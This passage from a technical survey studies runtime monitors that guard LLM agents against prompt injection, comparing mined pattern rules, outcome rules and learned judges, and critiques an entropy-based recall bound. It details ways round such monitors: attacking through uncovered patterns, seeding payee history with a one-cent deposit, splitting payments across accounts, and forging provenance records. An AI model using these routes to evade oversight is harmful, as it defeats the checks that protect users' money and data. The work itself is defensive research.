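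False alarms are a more plausible reason than computing power to keep a list of rules short. If each of 1,024 rules flags one harmless run in 10,000, and no two rules flag the same run, together they flag about 10% of harmless runs. Someone also has to write and check all those rules.

Writing a rule about the harm itself is often better. For the rule against sending messages after reading files, Schneider gives an automaton with only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and rejects any send from then on, whatever the agent does in between. If the agent has 18 other tools and makes up to four other calls between the read and the send, there are 111,151 possible sequences, and the automaton catches all of them. If an analyst counted each sequence as a separate pattern and all were equally common, the entropy would be almost 17 bits and C(8) would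 be less than 0.01%.

Entropy depends partly on how finely someone divides attacks into patterns. If an analyst described all 111,151 sequences as one pattern, "read, then send", the entropy would drop to zero although the attacks hadn't changed. In Zhang's experiments, an algorithm groups patterns with similar sets of tool calls, and the measured entropy depends on that grouping. The theorem would hold if a pattern were defined as whatever a single rule catches, but it would then be close to a tautology, and the entropy would depend on the rules as well as the attacks.

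A pattern rule describes a sequence of steps, and an outcome rule describes the forbidden result. The payee rule from the banking example is an outcome rule because it checks where the money goes, not how the agent came to send it. Computer security had a version of this distinction twenty years ago. *Towards automatic generation of vulnerability-based signatures* (Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, 2006) derives each signature from the program flaw that an attack exploits, so that the signature still works when attackers disguise their code differently in every copy. A signature that describes the set of inputs that trigger a flaw, for instance as a regular expression, matches every exploit of that flaw. A regular expression is equivalent to a finite automaton, so here too one finite-state monitor can cover an unlimited number of attacks.

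*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that sends email and payments under three outcome rules. It may not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, transfer more than a fixed amount per day to any one recipient, or send anything after the user revokes its access. To enforce the second rule, a monitor keeps a running total for each recipient and day. Suppose the limit is $1,000 and an attacker wants $1,200 sent to one recipient in a day. There are 2,048 ways to divide that amount into a sequence of payments in multiples of $100. In every case, the monitor stops the payment that would take the total over $1,000.

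Ray also proves when a gate can enforce such a policy perfectly, stopping every violation without interfering with any run that complies. The policy must be a safety property, and the gate's automaton must be able to recognise which prefixes are still acceptable. Neither condition depends on how many routes lead to a violation. The automaton may store values and keep counters, so it can do more than a finite-state monitor.

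The result assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any yes-or-no questions its rules depend on. For the payment limit, the answers come from amounts and a trusted clock. The email rule depends on whether a message contains personal data, and Ray expects that only a fallible judge can decide this. An agent can paraphrase or translate a medical record, and a check for the original text would miss it.

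A designer can avoid the question with a stricter rule, such as forbidding an agent that has read private files from emailing anyone outside the approved list. This is Schneider's two-state automaton with a list of recipients added. It catches the paraphrase, but it also stops an agent that has read a medical record from emailing a restaurant to confirm a booking. Rules that label individual pieces of data and track the labels are more precise. Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent information flow generally enforce a stricter policy of this kind, because they can't enforce the exact one.

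Some harms have no such substitute. *Tether* (2026), which presents a system that enforces formal policies on agents, estimates that 28.2% of the traces in the MonitoringBenchHonest collection and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena can't be judged without a language model that reads their content. This limit comes from what formal monitors can interpret, so it would remain even if the attacks in those traces all followed a single pattern.

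Outcome rules can also look more capable in tests than they are. Kekatos and colleagues found that a few general rules covered a substantial share of recorded attacks, which suggests that each attack pattern doesn't need its own rule. But on the existing benchmarks, these rules mostly just detected certain types of action. For example, a rule that flags every transfer catches fraudulent transfers regardless of how the attack led to them, but it also flags honest ones.

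Zhang extends the bound to "behavioral allowlists", which describe permitted behavior and flag everything else. The extension fails for the same reason. Lee and Xiang used entropy to predict how well detectors would work long before Zhang, but they measured the entropy of normal behavior. In their simplest example, a user only ever runs the command `mail`. The entropy of this user's commands is zero, and the rule "anything other than `mail` is suspicious" catches every other command. If an attacker chose among a thousand other commands with equal probability, the attack entropy would be about 10 bits and recall would still be 100%.

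The variety of harmless runs limits an allowlist, as with the sequence lists for Unix programs. An operator using this kind of monitor should therefore measure how diverse normal behavior is before considering how diverse the attacks are.

### When the attacker picks the pattern

Recall is an average over attacks, so it is informative only if future attacks resemble the ones in the sample. An attacker who knows the rules, or discovers them by trial and error, can use a pattern that no rule covers. In the concentrated example, eight rules catch 94.4% of attacks but leave 56 patterns uncovered, and an attacker who uses only those patterns is never caught.

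This attacker's distribution has an entropy of zero. Zhang recommends estimating entropy from a sample of attacks before deployment, and predicts a recall above 50% if the estimate is below 0.5 bits. For an attacker who repeats one uncovered pattern, the estimate would be as favorable as possible, but recall would be zero. Zhang acknowledges that attackers may adapt and warns that they could deliberately make their attacks more diverse, but an attacker who has one uncovered pattern can evade the rules without doing so.

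High average recall still hinders an attacker who has to guess. If each attempt follows a pattern drawn at random from the concentrated distribution, the attacker needs about 18 attempts on average to get past the rules, and most of those set off an alarm. In the dispersed case, the average is 1.14 attempts. An operator who locks the account after the third alarm benefits greatly from that difference, at least until the attacker learns which patterns to avoid.

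An attacker who plants text in an email doesn't fully control the steps of the attack, because the agent decides which tools to call. The agent's habits may steer most attacks into a few patterns, but relying on those habits would be risky because planted text can also name the steps to take. In the attack that ends by deleting the last copy of a patent application, the attacker asks for each step in turn.

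An operator defending against a deliberate attacker needs to know whether the rules leave any route to the harm uncovered. Outcome rules make this easier to check because the operator no longer has to list the routes. The operator still has to check how the rule defines the harm and whether the monitor can detect it.

The payee rule defines known payees too broadly because it includes past senders. An attacker could pay one cent into the victim's account so that the next lookup returns the attacker's account, then use the planted email to request that a much larger sum be sent back. Counting only accounts that the user has paid before would prevent this. The daily limit also applies to each recipient separately, so an attacker with two accounts can collect $600 in each.

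Tests with adaptive attackers favor checks on outcomes, though the best available evidence concerns a simple harm, the leaking of secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker built from a language model that invented injections and used the defender's responses to refine its strategy over hundreds of rounds. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defense configurations meant to keep embedded secrets from leaking. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

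If those attacks were independent and all of the same kind, zero leaks in 15,000 would suggest a leak rate below about 0.02%. The figure is only a rough guide because the attacks weren't independent; each round built on earlier ones. The task also suits a filter unusually well, because the operator knows the secrets in advance and has only one output channel to guard. An agent with a mailbox and a bank account has many such channels, and code can't tell whether the user wanted a payment by searching for a string.

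The same problem affects defenses that don't use written rules. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that developers designed and tested several common defenses using fixed sets of handwritten injections, although skilled attackers can adapt and get around these defenses. Similarly, a model trained on known attacks may fail on attacks it hasn't seen, even in the same scenario.

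### Whether probabilistic monitors escape the limit

Zhang recommends probabilistic monitors when entropy is high. According to *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, the bound does not apply to Markov chains and neural classifiers because they can "capture distributional spread". The paper has no theorem supporting this claim, and its experiments test only rules.

Once its threshold is fixed, a deterministic probabilistic monitor raises an alarm on some prefixes and not on others, just as a rule does. A Markov chain with a threshold can even be a finite-state monitor, if its estimate depends only on the current state. Any advantage over a fixed rule set must therefore come from which prefixes the monitor flags rather than from its use of probabilities.

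A classifier could be trained on examples of eight of the 64 equally common patterns in the dispersed case. If it only memorises them, its recall is at most 12.5%, the same as for eight pattern rules. If it instead catches 95% of attacks with familiar patterns and 40% of the others, its recall is 0.125 × 0.95 + 0.875 × 0.40, or about 47%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the 40%, which measures how well the classifier generalises to unseen patterns. That figure means little without the false-positive rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm at random on 40% of all runs would also catch 40% of unseen attacks.

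So a probabilistic monitor exceeds the ceiling only by covering patterns outside its training examples, and an outcome rule does that too. The person who writes an outcome rule makes it general by hand, and anyone can check which runs it covers. A learned monitor may cover harms that no one managed to define, but testers have to measure its coverage by experiment.

Both kinds of monitor are also limited by the information they see. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that this information determines the lowest false-alarm rate a monitor can have for each rate of missed attacks. Suppose a monitor sees only tool names, and the sequence `read_inbox`, `get_transactions`, `send_money` occurs in 30% of attacks and 10% of harmless runs. To catch all those attacks, the monitor has to flag all those harmless runs too. Flagging the sequence at random half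 the time would catch half of those attacks and halve the false alarms. The monitor can do better only with more information, such as the recipient of the transfer.

This result assumes that the monitor's decisions don't change what the agent does next and that the distribution of attacks stays the same. Attackers can break the second assumption. Ray shows that the guarantee for a threshold calibrated on ordinary data holds only if the violations in deployment resemble those in the calibration set. An attacker can avoid the guarantee by rewriting an action so that the judge scores it as less suspicious, without having to defeat any particular rule.

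Evidence on how well learned monitors generalise is mixed, and much of it concerns single prompts rather than agent traces. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested learned guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 written for the study. All the guardrails did worse on the new prompts. The best one on the public set, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, perhaps because its training data had included some of the public prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports large performance gaps between tests that mix all data sets and tests that leave one out of training.

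An LLM judge might cope better with diverse attacks because its training data already covers many kinds. *StepShield* (2026) removed one category of attack at a time from the examples in a judge's prompt, and the judge's score for early intervention fell by 0.02 on average. For a monitor made of fixed text-matching rules, the reported average drop was 0.07, with drops of 0.14 for supply-chain attacks and 0.11 for attempts to stay hidden in a system.

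That comparison is weaker than it looks. The fixed rules had no training phase, so the researchers could only remove a category from the evaluation. The judge was no longer given examples of the category, but it kept whatever it had already learned about such attacks. The result shows that this judge hardly needed the examples, but not how it would handle a kind of attack that was absent from all its training.

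Training a monitor on some attack patterns and measuring its recall and false alarms on others would settle the matter for agents, but few developers have run this test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines how developers evaluated several existing detectors. Skynet's developers tested it on unseen types of anomaly. TrajAD's developers held out whole domains, but the anomalies were procedural errors rather than attacks. SentinelAgent's developers reported no such test.

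## Eight mined rules tested on eight models

For *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, Zhang took eight rules derived from 847 attack traces of an agent running on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and tried them on other models. The test covered eight models, and all the data come from AgentDojo's banking suite. Zhang later suppressed two of the rules because they raised too many false alarms.

### How rules come out of traces

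Rule mining searches recorded runs for sequences of calls that recur in attacks. In a hypothetical set of 100 attack traces, `send_money` might follow `read_inbox` within five calls in 60 traces, `update_password` might do so in 15, and some other harmful call in 2. A miner that requires at least ten occurrences would turn the first two pairs into rules and drop the third. This method requires a collection of attacks, though nobody has to imagine them in advance, and the rules will reflect the call patterns typical of the model that carried out those attacks.

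Rules mined only from attacks don't account for honest users who also ask the agent to read an invoice and pay it. If the first pair also occurs in 20 of 50 harmless runs, its rule has a false-positive rate of 40%. Suppressing the rule removes those false alarms, but the monitor then misses every attack that only this rule caught.

*AutoSpec* (2026) describes a method that uses both kinds of error to revise rules. The method starts with rules written by experts and runs them on traces labelled safe or unsafe. It collects the unsafe traces the rules missed and the safe ones they flagged, generates edits to fix these cases, and checks the candidates before choosing one. In the invoice example, such a method could keep the rule and add a condition on the payee.

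### Entropy and recall across the models

Zhang's main result is that recall was high for models whose attacks had low entropy and very low for Gemini models, whose attacks had high entropy.

| Model | Entropy | Ceiling C(8) | Observed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 0.19 bits | over 90% | 75% |
| GPT models | about 0.24 bits | over 90% | 68–75% |
| two other models | under 1 bit | over 50% | 31% and 25% |
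| gemini-2.5-flash | 2.81 bits | 27% | 6% |
| other Gemini | about 2.8 bits | under 31% | up to 13% |

Across the eight models, the correlation between entropy and recall is −0.87 (p = 0.005), so a linear fit explains 76% of the variance in recall. When Zhang left out one model at a time, the correlation stayed between −0.91 and −0.82. Elo scores, which rate a model's general ability, had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with recall.

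Eight points can't determine a correlation precisely. Zhang's 95% interval, from −0.98 to −0.78, comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the eight models. The usual formula for eight independent points gives a much wider interval, from −0.98 to −0.43. The points also aren't fully independent, because several models belong to the same family. Leaving out one Gemini model still leaves another in the data, so a better check would leave out the whole family. Among the models with entropies below one bit, recall ranges from 25% to 75%, which the theorem doesn't explain.

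Each model's similarity to gpt-4o-mini might also explain the results in the table. Rules mined from one model's attacks should work well on models that attack in the same way and poorly on a model that attacks differently, even if that model repeats one pattern every time. Learned monitors can have the same problem. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) trained detectors for hidden malicious behavior on the traces of one model at a time. The detectors averaged 92.7% accuracy on the model they were trained on and 49.2% on other models, which is no better than guessing.

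### All attacks or only the missed ones

Zhang's paper is inconsistent about which attacks the entropy describes. In one place the patterns come from all attack traces, and in another only from attacks that the rules missed. The theorem needs the first version. Under the second, C(8) is the share of missed attacks that eight additional rules could catch, which does not limit the recall of the tested rules.

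The reported numbers fit the second version better. According to Zhang, one pattern covers about 96% of attacks on the GPT and DeepSeek models. If each rule matched exactly one pattern, as the theorem assumes, recall should be at least 96% with a rule for that pattern and at most 4% without one. The observed recall of 68% to 75% would then be impossible.

There is no contradiction if the 0.19 bits for deepseek-chat describe only the quarter of attacks that the rules missed. An entropy that low means at least 90% of the misses follow one pattern. A ninth rule for that pattern would raise recall from 75% to more than 97%, though perhaps with more false alarms.

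The Gemini counts support the same conclusion. *AutoDojo* (2026) counts 144 attack cases in the banking suite, one for each pairing of 16 user tasks with nine planted instructions. Catching 9 of them gives a recall of 6% and leaves 135 misses, which is the number of gemini-2.5-flash attacks that Zhang sorted into patterns.

If the entropy is calculated from missed attacks, some of the correlation may arise because recall affects entropy. Rules that catch most attacks leave few misses, and a small set of misses is likely to contain fewer patterns.

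The number 144 raises another doubt, because it includes every pairing whether or not the agent obeyed the planted instruction. In the recorded banking runs that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, only 40% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. If Zhang's recall figure for Gemini includes failed attacks, it may be low partly because many runs contain no harmful call to catch. The matching counts don't prove that the figure includes failed attacks, but a replication should report recall on successful attacks separately.

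### Recalculating the Gemini figures

The 2.81 bits reported for gemini-2.5-flash is log₂ 7, the entropy of seven equally common patterns. Zhang's clustering algorithm found seven patterns, but they contain only 54 of the 135 attacks. The other 81 fit no cluster, and the entropy calculation excludes them.

Without those 81 attacks, eight rules could cover all seven patterns and the ceiling would be 100%. The reported 27% ceiling and the reported entropy therefore can't come from the same set of attacks.

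Counting each of the 81 single attacks as a separate pattern puts both figures on the same basis. The seven clusters average about 7.7 attacks each and hold 40% of the total, so they contribute 0.4 × log₂(135/7.7), or 1.65 bits. The single attacks contribute 0.6 × log₂ 135, or 4.25 bits. The entropy is then about 5.9 bits, twice the reported value.

The ceiling also rises to 41%, because the best eight rules would cover the seven clusters and one of the single attacks, or 55 of 135 attacks. It could be higher if some of the 81 attacks share a pattern that the algorithm overlooked. With only six active rules, the right comparison for recall would be C(6), about 35%.

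### Why new rules for Gemini didn't help

Zhang also mined rules from Gemini's own attacks, and recall did not improve. The paper attributes this to the high entropy of the attacks. But 6% recall is far below the ceiling the theorem sets, whether that ceiling is 27% or 41%.

One possible reason is that the miner required more repetitions than a cluster of seven or eight attacks could supply. Zhang also observes that Gemini models use shorter chains of calls and send more calls in parallel. A rule that requires a trigger followed by a harmful call will miss an attack that has no trigger. It may also miss an attack that sends both calls together, because their order in the trace is arbitrary. In that case, a better abstraction or an outcome rule such as the payee check might raise recall without changing the diversity of the attacks.

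Zhang attributes the difference between models to how each follows instructions. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, found that on ordinary tasks the surrounding system mattered more. They built a finite automaton from the traces of four models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and it could replay every model's traces completely.

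Their result is compatible with large differences in entropy between the models. The automaton records only the last action, so a complete replay shows that the models use the same pairs of consecutive actions, but not how often they use each pair. One model might follow `read_inbox` with `send_money` in 96% of attacks and another in 10%, and the same automaton would accept both.

### The test before deployment

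Zhang's test for choosing a monitor has four steps:

1. Run at least 50 attacks on the agent, using the model that will be deployed, and record the traces.
2. Group the attacks into patterns and calculate each pattern's share of the sample.
3. Put these shares into the entropy formula. Statisticians call the result the plug-in estimate.
4. Use fixed rules if the estimate is below 0.5 bits and a probabilistic monitor if it is above 2.0. In between, assess the risks of the particular application.

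For example, if 50 attacks fall into three patterns of 40, 5 and 5, the estimate is 0.92 bits, which is in the intermediate zone.

Zhang correctly pairs the lower threshold with a ceiling above 90% for eight rules, because a ceiling of 90% or less requires an entropy of at least 1.17 bits. The upper threshold is supposed to correspond to a ceiling below 40%, but the seven equal patterns are a counterexample, since their entropy is 2.81 bits and eight rules can cover all of them.

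An operator who has collected and grouped 50 attacks can estimate the ceiling, C(8), without entropy by adding up the shares of the eight most common patterns. Replaying the actual rules on the 50 traces and on some harmless runs is better, because it estimates recall and false positives for the monitor that will be used. The rules should not have been mined from those same traces.

### Small samples and the proof

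The plug-in estimate of entropy is too low on average because small samples often miss rare patterns, and chance makes equally common patterns look unequal. A sample of one attack always gives zero bits. Fifty attacks drawn from 64 equally common patterns give about 5.0 bits on average, although the true entropy is 6 bits.

This bias can change the recommendation. In the earlier example of concentrated attacks, the true entropy is 0.72 bits. A typical sample of 50 attacks contains 47 with the common pattern and three with different rare patterns, which gives an estimate of 0.42 bits. About 61% of samples would give an estimate below the 0.5-bit threshold.

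*The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) derives the exact bias and shows that it can shrink slowly when many patterns are rare. If the patterns' shares fall off in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, halving the bias takes about four times as many attacks. *Adaptive Estimation of Shannon Entropy* (2015) shows that, in the worst case, the sample size needed for a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to the number of possible patterns. An operator who has seen three patterns in 50 attacks doesn't know how many others are possible.

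Zhang offers a guarantee that depends only on m̂, the number of patterns in the sample. To keep the error within ε bits with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of attacks N should satisfy

N ≥ (log m̂)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.3 bits and 95% confidence, Zhang calculates that 51 attacks are needed when there are three patterns and 226 when there are ten. The formula can't be right in general, because after a single attack m̂ is 1 and log m̂ is 0, so the estimate of zero bits would be guaranteed to be exact.

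In the proof, Zhang writes the estimate as an average of one term per attack, log(1/p̂), where p̂ is the fraction of the sample with that attack's pattern. Zhang then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded terms is likely to differ from its expected value.

These terms are not independent. Every p̂ is calculated from the whole sample, so changing one attack can change the terms of many others. The upper limit of each term is also log N, not log m̂ as Zhang assumes. For three patterns, log m̂ is 1.6 bits, but a pattern that occurs once in 50 attacks has a term of log 50, or 5.6 bits. Finally, the proof ignores the estimate's bias by treating its expected value as the true entropy.

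A valid proof can instead limit how much one attack changes the whole estimate. *Concentration bounds for entropy estimation of one-dimensional Gibbs measures* (2011) takes this approach and finds a change of order (log N)/N. For independent attacks, McDiarmid's inequality can turn a maximum change of 2(log N)/N into an error bound. An error of at most 0.3 bits with 95% confidence then requires about 16,000 attacks. This bound covers only the estimate's random variation around its average, which is itself biased.

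That number is very cautious. If there are only two patterns, with shares of 96% and 4%, the usual approximation for random error gives about ±0.25 bits with 50 attacks. Zhang's ±0.3 is reasonable in this case, but a sample of 50 can't rule out other patterns.

Attacks from a benchmark may not be independent either. The 847 traces used for mining come from a suite with 144 cases, so each case would appear about six times on average. Repeating a case shows how much the agent's behavior varies, but adds little information about attacks outside the benchmark.

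### What later measurements add

Zhang suggests ProbGuard for models like Gemini but did not test it, or any other probabilistic monitor, on these attacks. *Proactive Runtime Enforcement of LLM Agent Safety via Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) introduced ProbGuard and tested it on household agents and driving, not bank transfers.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the eight-model experiment. In the closest comparable study, by Kekatos and colleagues, five general rules caught at least 48.4% of successful attacks on each of 22 models in AgentDojo. Those rules mostly flag types of action, so the study doesn't test Zhang's sequence rules. It does show that a small set of fixed rules can avoid low recall on every model tested.

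Later work measures attack diversity in several ways, and the choice can matter a great deal. *ASPIRE* (2026) sorts successful attacks separately by consequence, injection method and placement of the injected text. Besides entropy, it uses the Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two randomly chosen attacks belong to different categories. This index gives rare patterns much less weight than entropy does. In the earlier example with one pattern at 90% and 1,024 rare ones, the entropy is 1.47 bits and the index is 19%, which better reflects how much a single rule can catch.

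*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) used models as the attackers and counted distinct sequences of attack phases. GPT-4o-mini produced 98 different sequences in 100 runs, whereas one pattern dominates the attacks on GPT models in Zhang's data. These results are compatible because a whole sequence of phases can vary in many more ways than a trigger and a harmful call. Even within the 2026 study, two models had nearly the same command entropy (5.13 and 5.16 bits), although they produced 0.28 and 0.69 distinct sequences per run, respectively.

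Sample size and the source of the attacks also affect the result. *AutoPI* (2026) compares attack generators using equal numbers of successful injections, because its diversity scores rise as more injections are included. Zhang's comparison would need a similar correction if the entropies came from misses, since models with higher recall would have fewer misses. In one training run in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the average distance between an attacking model's prompts fell to 64% of its initial value after 24 updates. An entropy measured with one attack generator may therefore be wrong for another, even if the agent stays the same.

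The models in Zhang's experiment are also out of date. *Tether* uses Gemini 3.8 Flash in its tests, several versions after the 2.5 Flash that produced the 6% recall. Newer models may batch calls differently or follow fewer planted instructions, and either could change both the entropy and the recall of the same eight rules.

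## Five general temporal rules replayed on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules about kinds of risky action, without tailoring them to any benchmark's tools, whereas Zhang mined rules from one model's attacks. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly and counted the alarms. No agent or language model ran during the experiment, so they tested every rule on the same behavior.

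The recordings came from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records with labels for safe and unsafe behavior.

### One form for five kinds of action

Each rule allows a risky action only if an approval came first. For destructive actions, the rule is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

In words, whenever the agent takes a destructive action a, someone has approved a by then. The other rules have the same form and differ only in the kind of action. The five kinds are:

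- destroying something, for example by deleting, cancelling or purging it
- removing a protection, for example by disabling or unlocking it
- committing money, through a transfer, a payment or a scheduled transaction
- sending data out, through an email, a share or an upload
- changing a configuration or operating a device

A script first maps each tool call to one of these kinds by looking for words in the tool's name. A call counts as destructive if the name contains `delete`, and as an approval if it contains `confirm`, `approve` or `consent`. Tools that only read data produce no event. This mapping makes some errors, and Kekatos and colleagues corrected two of them after seeing results.

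STAC chain 395 has four calls: `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The script drops the first two because they only read data. The third becomes approval(395) and the fourth becomes destructive(395). When MonPoly reaches the deletion, it finds an earlier approval in the same chain and raises no alarm. Chain 0 produces a single event, export(0). No approval precedes it, so MonPoly raises an alarm.

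The number in parentheses identifies the chain, not the item the agent deletes or sends, so one approval covers every later risky action in the same chain. If an agent confirmed the deletion of a temporary file and then emailed the customer database to a stranger, the rules would allow both. Every chain in STAC is an attack, including chain 395, so MonPoly missed an attack when it reported no violation there.

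### What the rules flagged

| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains, at the harmful last step | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Recall was lowest on R-Judge because the harm in most of its unsafe records is in what the agent writes, such as private information, misinformation or dangerous advice, which a rule about types of action can't detect. On STAC, Kekatos and colleagues attribute all 136 misses to final actions outside the five kinds, such as calendar changes and edits to spam rules, but at least one miss, chain 395, had a different cause.

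Results on AgentDojo varied widely between suites. In banking, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because honest users also ask the agent to move money. In the travel suite, they flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. The rule on sending data out contributed most to the total, flagging 491 successful attacks that the other rules missed. The rule on removing protections never raised an alarm, because AgentDojo has no tools for removing them.

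The rules also raised alarms in about 20% of the runs in which the attack failed (938 of 4,749). Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

The rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 1,012 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (52.4%), only at that call in another 342, and never in the remaining 577. When the alarm came before the final harmful call, the median lead was one call. A monitor that can hold back a call might stop an attack even if the alarm comes only at the final call, but a human reviewer needs some warning.

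Some of those early alarms may have been unrelated to the attack, because the agent is also working on the user's task and a legitimate payment triggers the same rule as a fraudulent one. The 52.4% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the rules gave early warning of the attack itself.

### Why the approval condition rarely mattered

If a trace contains no approvals, approved(a) is always false, and the rule for destructive actions reduces to

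□ ∀a ¬destructive(a)

This rule forbids all destructive actions. Its temporal part has no effect, and a list of forbidden words in tool names would give the same verdicts.

This happened on AgentDojo, where every run has exactly one user message, which sets the task at the start. An approval would have to come in a later user message, because it responds to something the agent proposes. None of AgentDojo's 68 tools records an approval either.

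STAC conversations average 2.61 user messages, so approvals are possible, but they are rare. A search of tool names found approvals in 6 of the 483 chains. A search of the users' messages for explicit permission found 39, but only three came before the harmful step. In R-Judge, 2 of 571 records contained an approval.

None of the three collections has timestamps, so they can't be used to test rules about elapsed time. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to demonstrate such rules. In one log, an export requires consent given within the past 24 hours. The user consents at hour 0, so an export at hour 12 passes and another at hour 48 violates the rule. The user consents again at hour 50, so an export at hour 60 passes. MonPoly gave the right verdict each time. This shows that the logic can express the rule, but not that the rule would catch real attacks.

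The researchers examined 1,980 recorded conversations from τ-bench to find out whether agent traces generally lack approvals. The company policy in τ-bench tells the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. Customers sent an average of 7.08 messages per conversation, and in 1,039 conversations (52.5%) they explicitly gave permission before the agent made a change. Each message giving permission followed an agent turn without a tool call, so the customer was probably answering a proposal. The shortage of approvals in the attack benchmarks therefore comes from how those benchmarks set up their conversations.

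The five rules would still need a better mapping to use τ-bench's approvals. None of its 26 tools records an approval, so the script would have to recognise permission in ordinary text. The search of customer messages found no permission in about 41% of the conversations in which the agent changed something, either because the agent skipped the confirmation or because the search missed the customer's wording. τ-bench also has no attack labels, so it can't measure recall.

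More approvals would do little against the attacks that Li and colleagues built, because the attacker is the one talking to the agent and would confirm whatever it asked. Asking the user works against a planted email because the real user can refuse. If the account is stolen, the approval would have to come from another person or through a channel that the attacker doesn't control.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after and trust domain, which indicates whether the data came from a trusted source. They add that the approval field will stay empty if the benchmark never lets the user approve anything.

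### Checking payees and recipients

The payee rule from the banking example uses history that AgentDojo does record. Kekatos and colleagues compared it with the general financial rule, which here flags any transfer. They did the same for email in the office suite, where a stricter rule flags a message only if the recipient has not appeared in a directory field, such as a contact or a meeting participant. These are the results for GPT-4o:

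| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% (456 of 576) | 44.0% (11 of 25) | 1.80 |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% (403 of 576) | 24.0% (6 of 25) | 2.92 |
| Any export of data | 42.5% (220 of 518) | 15.2% (7 of 46) | 2.79 |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% (203 of 518) | 10.9% (5 of 46) | 3.61 |

The last column divides recall by the false-positive rate. At a ratio of 1, a rule would flag the same share of harmless runs as of attacks, so an alarm would provide no evidence of an attack. Both stricter rules raise the ratio, which is the study's best evidence that using history improves a rule.

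The payee rule missed 53 attacks that the general rule flagged, but these may not be real losses in detection. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the attacker's account is never a genuine past counterparty, so the payee rule should still flag a transfer to it. In those runs, the general rule may have flagged the user's own payment while the attack did something else, such as change a password. Or the money may have gone through a tool that the payee rule doesn't cover.

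The drop of 20 percentage points in false positives is larger than usual. Across 22 models, the median reduction was 8 points, and the payee rule lowered the false-positive rate for 20 models and left it unchanged for two. In 700 harmless banking runs pooled from many models, it removed 75 alarms and added none. The reported p-value for this difference, about 5 × 10⁻²³, overstates the evidence because the models all worked on the same small set of tasks and the payee rule can't add alarms, since the general rule already flags every transfer.

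The benefit also shrinks when the other general rules remain active, because a harmless run that no longer triggers an alarm about a payment may still trigger a different one. With both stricter rules in the full set, recall over all four suites fell from 69.9% to 69.4% and the false-positive rate fell from 29.0% to 24.2%.

### When the attacker can write the history

A rule that relies on the trace can fail if an attacker can influence the trace. Provenance is the record of where a value in the trace came from, and the first version of the payee rule did not verify it. Kekatos and colleagues added false provenance for the attacker's account or address to runs that the stricter rules had flagged. The rules then accepted the recipient in 379 of 403 banking runs (94%) and 201 of 203 office runs (99%). The attack works even if the false record doesn't influence the agent, because only the monitor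 relies on it.

The repaired rule treats a value as trusted only if it comes from the answer to a lookup that the agent issued, so a similar-looking record that answers no lookup has no effect. With this change, the false provenance no longer worked in any of the flagged runs, and the rule's verdicts on the original traces stayed the same.

The drop to zero follows almost directly from the new definition, since none of the false records in the test was a response to a lookup. The unchanged results on ordinary runs are more informative, because they show that the repair doesn't worsen results on this benchmark and that a test without an adversary can't distinguish the weak rule from the repaired one.

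Kekatos and colleagues note that the repair fails if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or take over the tool that answers it. The repair can also fail when the lookup is genuine, because the one-cent payment described earlier puts the attacker's account into the real transaction records.

A benign tool may also pass on data from an untrusted source. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes PACT, a monitor that tracks all of a value's origins as the value moves between tools. If the agent fetches a web page and another tool summarises it, the summary's origins still include the web page. PACT can therefore block the summary from being used in a sensitive call, such as one that changes a system's configuration. A monitor that checks only the latest step would miss the summary's link to the web page. The repaired payee rule would have the same problem if, for instance,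 the bank's payee list included account numbers imported from emails.

Signing the trace would make later tampering easier to detect, but would not solve this problem. As *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, an unaltered trace can still contain a wrong inference about how its parts are related.

Kekatos and colleagues also suggest trusting only contacts that existed before the session, tying each approval to an exact payee and amount, and requiring explicit confirmation for new payees. Specific approvals would stop one confirmation from covering everything that follows, as it does in chain 395. The benchmarks don't record the necessary fields, so these proposals have not been tested.

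### Enforcing rules while the agent writes a call

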